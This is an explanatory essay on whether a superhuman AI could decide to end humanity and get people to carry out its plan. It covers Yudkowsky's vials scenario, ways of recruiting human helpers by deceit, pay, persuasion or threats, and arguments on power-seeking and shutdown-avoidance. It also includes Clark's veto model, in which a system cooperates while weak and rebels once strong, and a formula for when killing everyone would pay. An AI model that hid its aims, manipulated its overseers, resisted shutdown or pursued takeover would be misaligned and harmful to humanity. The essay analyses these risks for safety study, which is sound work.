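# Could a smarter-than-human AI decide to end humanity and get people to do it?

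## The scenario and the seven steps it depends on

In this scenario, an AI system has no body and no weapons but is more capable than any human. It chooses a course of action that ends with everyone dead, and it gets people to do the physical work by deceiving, paying, persuading or threatening them. This is a narrow part of the research on AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) surveys the main sources of danger.

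Experts disagree about whether anything like this could happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert statements into camps. One camp expects humanity to lose control of very advanced AI and, most likely, to die out. Another expects AI to take over a large share of human work but rejects outcomes like extinction. The debate intensified in September 2026, after several executives endorsed slowing AI development (Associated Press, *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios*, 2026).

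### An errand with some vials

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave one illustration of the scenario in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person but can at first act on the world only through people. Because people would carry out its orders only at human speed, Yudkowsky expected it to look for the shortest way to get a faster means of acting.

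In his example, the system emails orders to commercial laboratories, then finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving some vials by post and mixing them. That job might take about a week. The mixture is the start of a technology that lets the system build things for itself, so it no longer needs people. Extinction follows almost as a side effect, when the system rearranges the matter around it, including human bodies, for its own purposes.

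Yudkowsky offered this strictly as something he had thought of, not as a forecast. He supposed that a faster mind would find a better route, and added that if one path closed, the system would choose another. A *Book review* (2008) of the volume found the chapter's claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but pointed out that the argument requires only that moving first brings an important advantage. The example is useful because the person with the vials does something small that need not look dangerous.

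A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion. Persuasion is easy to overlook, and Yudkowsky (2006) complained in a draft of his chapter that the word makes people think of "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine that excels at chess or abstract mathematics but has no special skill with people. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. A system is misaligned when it has aims that its makers and users did not want, or behaves in ways that come from such aims.

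Extinction means the death of every human being. A plague that left ten thousand people alive would end civilisation as we know it, but it would not be extinction. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, which people could survive, perhaps in some comfort. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists the two as separate catastrophes, while Amadori and colleagues put both under the heading of an "extinction doctrine" because they are similarly grave and irrevocable. The term "existential risk" also covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which *Existential Risk* repeats, includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at ten per cent may therefore think extinction is less likely than that.

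### The seven steps

Showing that a superintelligence could do something doesn't show that it would. Yudkowsky named the mistake of inferring one from the other the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone argues that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument leaves out the premise that the system wants to bake them. He gave as another instance the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so people should not build one. He concluded that AI is very dangerous, but he wanted the premise about motive stated and defended.

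Once all the missing premises are in place, the story of the vials rests on seven.

1. Capability. Somebody builds a system that can out-think the people and institutions that might stop it. In the example it solves a scientific problem that has defeated human laboratories.
2. Divergent goals. The system pursues something other than what its makers intended, or a person has deliberately given it an aim that nearly everyone else would reject. A superintelligence without such a goal might solve the same problem and publish the answer.
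3. Motive to kill. Given those goals, a course of action that leaves nobody alive scores better than the alternatives. Strange goals alone do not guarantee this, since a system might get what it wants and leave people in peace.
4. Concealment. The system hides its aims from the people who train, test and monitor it, and later hides the plan while the plan is under way. Amadori and colleagues found this among the pathways that experts describe: a system acts cooperatively at first and then takes over suddenly.
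5. Recruitment of people. Enough people in the right places do what the plan requires. Each is a human intermediary, a person who carries out part of the system's plan, whatever the reason.
6. Sufficient means. What those people do adds up to something that can kill everyone, including islanders, submarine crews and anyone in a well-stocked bunker. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares later tried to make this concrete in a story about an AI called Sable, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined it in a study.
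7. Survival without humans. The system goes on running after the people who supply its electricity, spare parts and repairs are dead. Yudkowsky's system meets this condition through the technology that the vials begin.

The scenario needs all seven steps, though the last is needed for a different reason from the others. Nothing in physics prevents a machine from killing the people who keep it running, but a competent planner with aims for the future would not choose to, because it could not pursue those aims once its power failed. A system that had miscalculated, or whose only aim was human extinction, could skip this step.

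Because every step has to hold, the probability of the whole is a product. Write P(1) for the chance that the first step comes true, P(2 | 1) for the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(all seven) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(7 | 1, …, 6)

A person who gives each of the seven steps a 90 per cent chance gets about 48 per cent for the whole scenario. At 80 per cent each, the result is 21 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is below one per cent. The scenario can be no likelier than its least likely step, so if there is only a one in a hundred chance that the means of killing everyone exist, the chance of the whole scenario is at most one in a hundred, however sure the other six steps are.

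People are bad at estimating such products by intuition. Yudkowsky himself warned his readers about the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a more detailed story to be likelier even though each added detail makes it less probable. The vials, the laboratory and the gullible stranger make this particular scenario less likely, although they make the danger easier to picture.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give a number that is too low. This happens when someone estimates each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. A system that out-thinks every human institution is more likely to hide well, recruit well and find a workable means, so several of the probabilities rise together. The vials are also only one of an unknown number of possible paths, so their improbability counts much less against the general scenario, in which the system may use any means and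 any people, than against that path. If any necessary step is impossible, the scenario's probability is still zero.

Disasters short of extinction require fewer steps. An AI system that took permanent control but kept people alive to run the power stations would not need a motive to kill or the ability to survive without us. A catastrophe that killed a hundred million people could begin with a human group using a much weaker system that had no divergent goal. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, found that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. Evidence that AI systems deceive their users, or that strangers will run errands for a chatbot, is therefore relevant to many possible harms, of which extinction requires the most additional steps.

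### Three things "decides" can mean

A system can be said to decide on something if its planning compares courses of action and settles on one. A chess program decides to give up a bishop in this sense, though nobody thinks it has feelings about it. Even with this definition, it is ambiguous whether an AI could decide that humanity should end, because extinction can enter a plan in three ways.

An AI could pursue human extinction as a means to something else. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an instrumental goal, as distinct from a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake. People might switch the system off or build a second superintelligence with different aims, and killing them would remove both dangers. The system would then have a reason to kill people only as long as they were a threat or an obstacle, and a few hundred survivors without computers would not be.

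Extinction can also be a side effect that the system foresees and is indifferent to. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the machine "neither hates you, nor loves you", but has another use for the atoms people are made of. A demolition crew makes the same sort of decision when it knows swallows are nesting in the roof and goes ahead on schedule. The system "decides" to end humanity only in a loose sense, since it never considers whether humanity should exist. The danger depends on how much of the planet the system's projects consume, and even a slight preference for keeping people alive might change the plan.

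Extinction can also be the system's goal in itself. The system might adopt that goal on moral grounds, for instance by reasoning that human life contains more suffering than happiness, or that other species would fare better without us. Or a person might give it the goal. The system would then be aligned with that user, so a perfect method for making AI obedient would not help. This is the only one of the three meanings in which the system has a reason to hunt down every last survivor. It also matches the wording of the question most closely, because the system has concluded that humanity should end.

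### Four ways to get people to help

Yudkowsky lists three ways a system could recruit a human intermediary, which are paying, blackmailing and fooling them. He leaves out a fourth, persuasion. The four differ in what the person knows and in what happens if the person has second thoughts.

Deceit gives the person a false belief about the act. The man with the vials might think he is testing a product for a small company. He would then be an unwitting intermediary, someone who does not know what the act is for or that an AI is behind it. His conscience would not stop him, because he would see nothing wrong with what he was doing.

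Pay works on people who may know very little about the task and don't ask. Much freelance work is already like this, in that the worker never meets the client or learns what the task is for. In practice, a payment usually comes with some explanation of the job's purpose, so pay and deceit tend to be used together.

Persuasion changes what the person wants. The system may win someone over to a cause, or build enough trust or affection that they help because it asked. Threats make refusing worse for the person without changing what they want, for instance by putting them at risk of having a secret exposed or a relative harmed. A threatened person knows that something is wrong and has a strong reason to go to the police, so threats are the riskiest method for a system that depends on concealment.

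Deceit has an advantage over the other ways of getting people to help end the world. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) observed that few people would prefer to destroy the world, and that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world in which to pursue their goals. He expected that those who did destroy it would be astonished to learn what they had done. A system that openly recruited people for human extinction would find few willing, but millions would open a parcel if it asked them to.

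An AI's attempt at persuasion is more likely to succeed if it asks for something less than mass murder. The experts Amadori and colleagues surveyed worry about systems that win public sympathy by taking on human traits, make themselves indispensable to powerful people, or persuade their developers to give them more autonomy. In these cases, people help by leaving the machine switched on and giving it access, without preparing anything lethal themselves, and they may have decent reasons for doing so.

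How many people the system needs depends on how it plans to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's example needs one person for an afternoon, because the vials hold a technology so powerful that one errand is enough to start it. Without such a technology, the system may need thousands of people over several years, some with scarce skills. The plan is then much harder to hide, because each recruit might talk, compare notes with a colleague or look up the address on the invoice. A critic can accept that one stranger would open a parcel for money and still doubt that a plan made of such errands could kill everyone.

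### The comparison with science fiction

The Czech writer Karel Čapek told a similar story in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". Artificial workers rebel and kill every human except one. They rebel after a scientist makes some of them more like people, and their leader wants to be a master himself. Čapek also saw the difficulty in the seventh step. Before the massacre, a human character burns the formula for making robots, so the victors cannot replace themselves and face extinction too.

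The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is closer to the scenario because its AI acts through people. An American defence computer that controls nuclear missiles joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to fire unless governments obey. They obey, and even have a scientist shot when the computer demands it. But Colossus wants to govern humanity and abolish war, so the film depicts disempowerment by threats. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet does try to exterminate humanity, but it starts a nuclear war and sends armed machines after the survivors, so it doesn't need to recruit anyone.

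These stories include hatred, consciousness and robot armies, none of which the argument needs. Yudkowsky's example of hatred was *The Matrix*, in which a computer program confesses its disgust with humanity and its face shows disgust as a human's would. He thought audiences accept this because people expect any powerful mind to resemble their own. The seven steps require a system that plans well, whether or not it is conscious. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could already build whatever it liked would not bother with robot armies, and before that stage it can use people.

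Fiction also distorts how evenly matched the two sides would be. Yudkowsky, crediting Bostrom, argued that a good story needs an enemy strong enough to create tension but weak enough to lose in the end, which rules out hopelessly one-sided fights. Viewers who have watched humans beat the machines many times may overestimate humanity's chances, or may dismiss the whole subject as silly.

Neither reaction is a good guide. An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Writers would have invented murderous machines in either case, because audiences like them. Novelists imagined both travel to the moon and an invasion from Mars, and only the first has happened, for reasons to do with rockets and the climate of Mars. The research on AI and extinction developed separately from the fiction. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's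 Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it back to remarks by the mathematician Alan Turing. Its arguments may be wrong, but a resemblance to *R.U.R.* cannot show that they are, because Čapek's play was staged more than twenty years before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

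## Arguments that a capable AI would seek power over people

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses which together suggest that a machine could come into conflict with people even if nobody built it to be hostile. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. If both are true, a capable system might have goals its makers did not want, and might also have a reason to stop them from interfering. This argument does not assume that machines would first have to become more like people, as Čapek's robots did.

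### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill in reasoning from ends to means. A system could therefore be brilliant at chemistry and diplomacy and use both to make as many paperclips as possible, his stock example. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds that its overriding goal might be to dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

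*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that intelligence takes a goal as given and works within it. The paper therefore rejects what it calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, which holds that an agent that thinks far enough ahead will consider everyone its actions affect and avoid losses it cannot undo, because these things bear on its chances of achieving any goal. This thesis is a version, based on prudence, of the common objection that a truly intelligent system would see that killing people is wrong. Prudence gives an agent a reason to consider people only so far as they can help or hinder it, so it protects them somewhat while they are strong, and much less once a system can out-think all of them.

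Another version is that a superintelligence would behave well because it would presumably know more about ethics than any human. But knowing that an act is wrong is different from caring about it. A fraudster who preys on pensioners understands that they will suffer, and he uses that understanding to pick his victims. Some philosophers think that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without feeling moved to act on it. If they are right, some of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom considered possible are not. But their view is reassuring only if it holds for every mind that people could build, including minds with nothing like human sympathy.

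Language models learn from human writing, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without values would be helpless, because it could not tell which of countless possibilities were worth considering. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test based on science fiction, similarly concludes from data that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip case unlikely.

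These are reasons to think that one way of building AI tends to produce roughly human values. They don't show that intelligence alone would produce them, since the models got their values from human writing, but they do affect how likely bad goals are. Gallow notes that training a system for a task is more likely to produce a system with that task as its goal than one with a goal picked at random from all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence by itself would bring good values, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

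### Why different goals can call for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued at the start of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special precautions (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). Nobody has to program in these tendencies, because they help the robot win. It can't play while switched off, and more computing power lets it win more games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made the same point about a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

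Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The second is the least obvious. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to dislike them, because the world would then probably end up with fewer paperclips. Later writers grouped most of the list together as forms of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so an agent with bad objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it, "other things equal".

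That qualification matters because a real incentive can be outweighed by a stronger one. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that the reasoning does not imply every AI system will try to protect itself. Philosophers also dispute individual entries on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it wants, because it no longer has that goal.

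### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this reasoning mathematically, using Markov decision processes, which are standard models of choice in stages. In these models, each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

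In a simple example, an agent must go left or right at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a single end state, shutdown, and stays there forever. If it goes right, it can choose among three other end states and stays forever in the one it picks. The agent cares only about which end state it reaches.

We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, for instance by picking random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance of a tie is zero, so exactly one end state is the best. Nothing distinguishes the four in advance, so each has a one in four chance of being that state. Three of them lie to the right, and an optimal agent therefore goes right with probability 3/4. With n end states on the right, the same reasoning gives

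P(the best end state lies to the right) = n / (n + 1)

If an agent could end up in nine states besides shutdown, a random goal has a 90 per cent chance of favouring one of them over shutdown, and with 999 such states the chance is 99.9 per cent. The agent need not dislike shutdown, which is just one of many possible outcomes. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player who touches a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghosts, even those unrelated to the game's score.

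The general theorem does not require independent random draws. Turner and colleagues took any reward function and considered every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. If a function puts its highest number on shutdown, swapping that number with the one on an end state to the right gives a function that favours going right. They proved that at least half of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown, which is what they mean by "most". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters when there are three other end states, which matches the example.

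Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals and leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one end state averages 1/2, while an agent that can choose among three averages 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with a higher average. This definition does not guarantee that seeking power is optimal. In one environment they constructed, the more powerful route is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

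### What the theorem takes for granted

Applying the fork example to a real AI system requires assuming a lot about where goals come from. The theorem counts all the reassignments of rewards equally, as if a system were equally likely to end up with any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that doing so may be hard.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the counting argument. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have had the swapped values, given how he learned the ones he has. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of reassigning the values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely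 to commit one. Similarly, he argues, an AI that would accept shutdown need not have that preference by luck, if its training reliably teaches it that disempowering humanity would be worse.

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Treating the reward function as the agent's goal is a further problem, because reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that adjusts a system during training, and the finished system may pursue something else. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the work, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He recommended his later work with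 Tadepalli as more realistic. It extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. The conclusion still concerns most settings of the parameter, so it provides little evidence about the settings that training would produce.

Another assumption is that shutdown counts as one state. Thorstad imagines designers replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps most agents would go, which would give designers an easy remedy for power-seeking. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, which would mean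 that the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

Turner and colleagues' argument is weakest in the step from avoiding shutdown to taking power from people. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking in their sense, which means keeping options open, disempowers other agents. An agent could, for example, keep its options open in order to save whales, without taking power from people.

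### How much random goals can tell us

Gallow reached a more sceptical result with different mathematics. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, drew her desires at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices would be rational for her. In a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If she has three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her choice.

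Gallow found three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires unchanged, and towards choices that give her more options later. He found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. By a bias he means only that Sia is more likely to choose an option than she would be if all her options were equally likely. If she has ten options, one that she takes 11 per cent of the time counts as favoured. Gallow stressed this in an online discussion of the paper, where he also pointed out that Sia's goal can be achieved even if she is not around. Many different things could happen after she is switched off, and she may care a great deal about which of them do.

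He also distinguishes between whether something would be useful to have and whether it is worth trying to get. A billion dollars would help him pursue his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to redesign its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

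In a footnote to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that Gallow deals mostly with single decisions, whereas an AI would seek power through a series of them. This matters because the best plans for very different goals may begin the same way. In an example from Turner's post, if you had to get to a random point on Earth as quickly as possible, you would probably start by driving to the nearest airport, although no destination is likelier than any other. Turner points out that someone with a private jet that can land anywhere doesn't need the airport. Similarly, a system that can already achieve its goals may not need more power first.

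Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proved that if one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the option improves the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and would accept a small risk to do so. Survival usually fits this description if we assume that a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow does not assume this, and allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about, so doing nothing while alive and being dead may be different outcomes to her. Much of the disagreement over survival therefore comes from how each philosopher divides up the possible outcomes, and neither approach establishes how a trained system would divide them.

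### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad's main complaint is that people argue for a modest claim and then rely on a much bolder one. He distinguishes three.

- Goal Realization: several things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
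- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent without Goal Pursuit being true in any drastic form. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even less likely to be true. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank for the money, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, as well as impractical.

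One objection is that Thorstad is a decent person and a misaligned AI might not be. He answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. To threaten humanity, a system would have to be badly misaligned in a particular way, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or valuing something else so much that it outweighed this harm. Someone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why training would produce such a system, and Thorstad examines the two usual explanations.

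Reward mis-specification happens when designers reward something that is only a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a much more capable system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of compounds.

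Goal misgeneralization happens when a goal that works well in training leads to bad results in a new setting. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests when researchers moved it elsewhere.

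Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that some will escape notice, particularly if a system has a reason to hide its goals, but he denies that anyone has shown they will become catastrophic. The clearest examples involve very simple systems that, unlike language models, could not have understood what their designers meant. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

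The conversation with GPT-4o is good evidence against the fear that a superintelligence would take its instructions absurdly literally, but it is weak evidence about motives. A system might describe the right thing to do and then do something else, as people often do, and only tests of how systems act can settle how common that is. The point about wider training is more persuasive, although developers cannot safely give a system a real chance to overpower everyone to see how it behaves. They can stage such a chance, but a capable system may realise that it is staged. Even so, Thorstad is right about where the burden of proof lies. The bucket and key examples show that training can go wrong, but not how badly it would go wrong in a system that understands human morality.

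### Scruples under pressure

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values several things at once, and some critics of the power-seeking argument expect AI systems to have several values too. They think a capable agent would not put all its effort into one goal. Heylighen observes that a person buying a product weighs its price, safety, reliability and looks without a formula for combining them. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that reaching a goal meant keeping many variables within acceptable limits. An agent like that would stop when things were good enough. Others suggest that training leaves a system with competing habits that different situations trigger, in which case it may have no overall goal to maximise.

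Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system can have many motives and still respond to incentives. They argue that any generally intelligent system will be able to plan, and will therefore find that control over others is useful. They add that even a system that acted out of habit could have dangerous habits, because training strengthens habits that get results.

They also cite Carlsmith for the claim that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. This complicates Thorstad's bank example. A scruple that an agent weighs against other considerations can be outweighed, and it may never have been seriously tested. Someone who would not steal a thousand pounds at some risk of prison might behave differently if offered the whole world at no risk. A superintelligence could stand to gain nearly everything it wants at almost no risk, so a weak scruple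 that held in every ordinary situation might fail in that one. Thorstad could answer that his own scruples would hold, since he has already supposed that he would get away with the robbery. He could also say that some scruples are absolute prohibitions, which do not weaken as the prize grows. We can only guess how many people would seize the world if they could, and whether training can give a machine firm prohibitions is an engineering question.

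A related dispute concerns how much power is enough. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions whether existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal support the conclusion that a capable AI would be dangerous. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his argument, seeking extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than seeking a moderate amount, and it has drawbacks of its own. They respond that this depends on the goal. "Maximise pleasure" has no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight", and companies have commercial reasons to build systems with open-ended goals. They also think that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity easily, and so with few drawbacks. Gallow had already objected to arguments of that sort. A drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small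 is assuming something about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

### The veto argument

Clark tries to avoid the whole business of counting goals. He starts with one fact about any AI system under human control, which is that people can change its goal or switch it off. He calls this the veto. Take a goal that needs the system to keep running for some time with its aims unchanged. If people might use the veto before the system has finished, its expected success is

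X − d

where X is what it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, and d is the probability that someone intervenes multiplied by the expected loss if they do. Reducing that probability raises expected success, other things equal. The argument applies to each such goal separately, so it does not matter how likely the various goals are. Clark concedes to Gallow that random desires give no bias towards survival, and replies that he doesn't need one.

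An AI's incentive to rebel can depend on how likely the rebellion is to succeed. Suppose a system scores complete success at 100 and failure at 0, and expects a 5 per cent chance that its overseers will shut it down. Its expected score is 95 if it leaves them alone. It could try to disable their control, but a failed attempt would mean certain shutdown. If the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, trying lowers the expected score to 90, so the system does better to leave the overseers alone. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, trying raises the expected score to 99. If it cared about nothing else, the system would therefore cooperate while it was weak and rebel once it was strong, with no change in its goal.

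Clark's argument holds only under several conditions. The system's goal must not have human welfare as an essential part, and the system must see no benefit in oversight. If it thinks its overseers might catch its mistakes, or might know better than it does what its goal should be, it may prefer to keep their oversight because it is partly useful. Clark admits that nobody knows how common systems with such settled goals are. He also grants that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive, but not its size, cannot predict what a system will do. A system might remove human control, but he also considers that it might comply, make itself indispensable, or influence the people who hold the veto so that they never use it.

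Clark's most original point concerns systems with good goals. An AI that aimed at human welfare would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone. It could still have a reason to manipulate its overseers, who might interfere because of lawsuits or political pressure rather than for anyone's good. The harm to a few hundred manipulated officials would be tiny compared with the welfare of eight billion people. Clark finds that this reason disappears if the system treats people's autonomy as something it may never violate, or if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the system to account. That brings the argument back to Thorstad. An agent that cares enough about people's control over their own future will not take it from them, and the veto argument gives no reason to think that such an agent is impossible or even rare.

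### What the arguments settle

Critics and defenders agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Thorstad does not dispute that power would help with many goals, and Gallow finds this plausible for at least some of the items on Bostrom's list. Neither assumes that intelligence alone would make a system good. The claim that a capable AI could have a reason to take power from people, even without hating them, is therefore well supported. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is not well supported, because it depends on facts that theorems about random goals cannot establish: whether training produces open-ended goals, how firmly a system holds its scruples, and how much it values human correction.

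Instrumental convergence predicts little about most decisions, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, as when a student picks medicine over law. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all such choices and also predict what agents with unknown goals will do. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has closed off almost no possibilities. The argument is therefore most useful for the kind of system that the extinction scenario assumes, and least useful for the systems that researchers can study safely. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to put on the wider case for catastrophe, since power-seeking tendencies may not be very hard to train away. Even an AI that did take control might have reasons to keep people alive.

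## Whether an AI with power would gain from killing everyone

An AI system could want power over people without wanting them dead, and many accounts of the danger don't distinguish the two. *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a 2023 web page from the research group AI Impacts, sets out what is apparently the most discussed extinction scenario in three steps. People build capable systems that have goals, the systems take control of the future, and they bring about a future that humans would "disprefer". The page mentions a plan to destroy humanity as one possible route to control, but the argument works equally well if everyone survives under the systems' control. To cause extinction, the systems would also need a reason to kill everyone, either as a way of taking control or after they had taken it.

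### What a system might gain or lose

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, collected the usual reasons for expecting an AI to kill people if it did not care about them at all. One is that the AI could use the energy stored in living things. The Sun offers vastly more, but Soares pointed out that the AI could take both, provided that it got more energy from plants, animals and people than it spent on collecting it. Another is that if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze.

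Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thought a more ordinary process was more likely. In a comment on Soares's post, he argued that an industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect, even if nobody enclosed the Sun.

People might also switch the system off or build a rival, which Soares thought could be a serious opponent even if people were not. The system could watch everyone to try to prevent this, but Soares thought killing them would be much easier, because they would keep trying to get round the surveillance. Another commenter replied that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

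That reply is persuasive for a system that has already taken control. People could build a rival only with advanced chips, data centres and a lot of electricity, and a system that controlled all of these would be no safer for killing farmers in the Andes. The reply is less persuasive while the system is still fighting for control and cannot guard every data centre.

A powerful AI could also have reasons to leave people alone. An attempt to kill everyone might fail, and anyone who discovered it would have an excellent reason to destroy the system. Even success could harm a system that still needed people to run power stations and repair machines. The system might also get more from people by trading with them than by robbing them. A very powerful system might be able to spare everyone while giving up almost nothing.

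### A worked comparison

A simple formula shows how these considerations interact. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers are not estimates from any published work.

Suppose that everything the system hopes to achieve is worth V. If it leaves people alive, there is a chance r that they will thwart it and it will lose all of V, but it also gets the benefit of what they supply, worth T. It therefore expects (1 − r)V + T. If it tries to kill everyone, there is a chance q that the attempt will fail and end the system, but it gains the resources that people were using, worth R. It then expects (1 − q)V + R. For simplicity, both expressions count T and R in full even if the system is thwarted or the attempt fails. Killing pays when

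rV + R > qV + T

Suppose a system depends on people and could easily lose a fight with them. Let V = 100, r = 0.02, R = 5, q = 0.3 and T = 10. Then rV + R = 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than qV + T = 30 + 10 = 40, so the system would not gain from killing everyone.

Now suppose that the same system has learned to run its own power stations and has found a reliable way to kill everyone, while people are close to completing a rival. Let r = 0.3, q = 0.01 and T = 0, with V and R unchanged. The left side is now 30 + 5 = 35 and the right side is 1, so the system would gain much more than it would lose by killing everyone. As in Clark's veto argument, the system's goal is unchanged, and only its strength, its independence and the threat from people are different.

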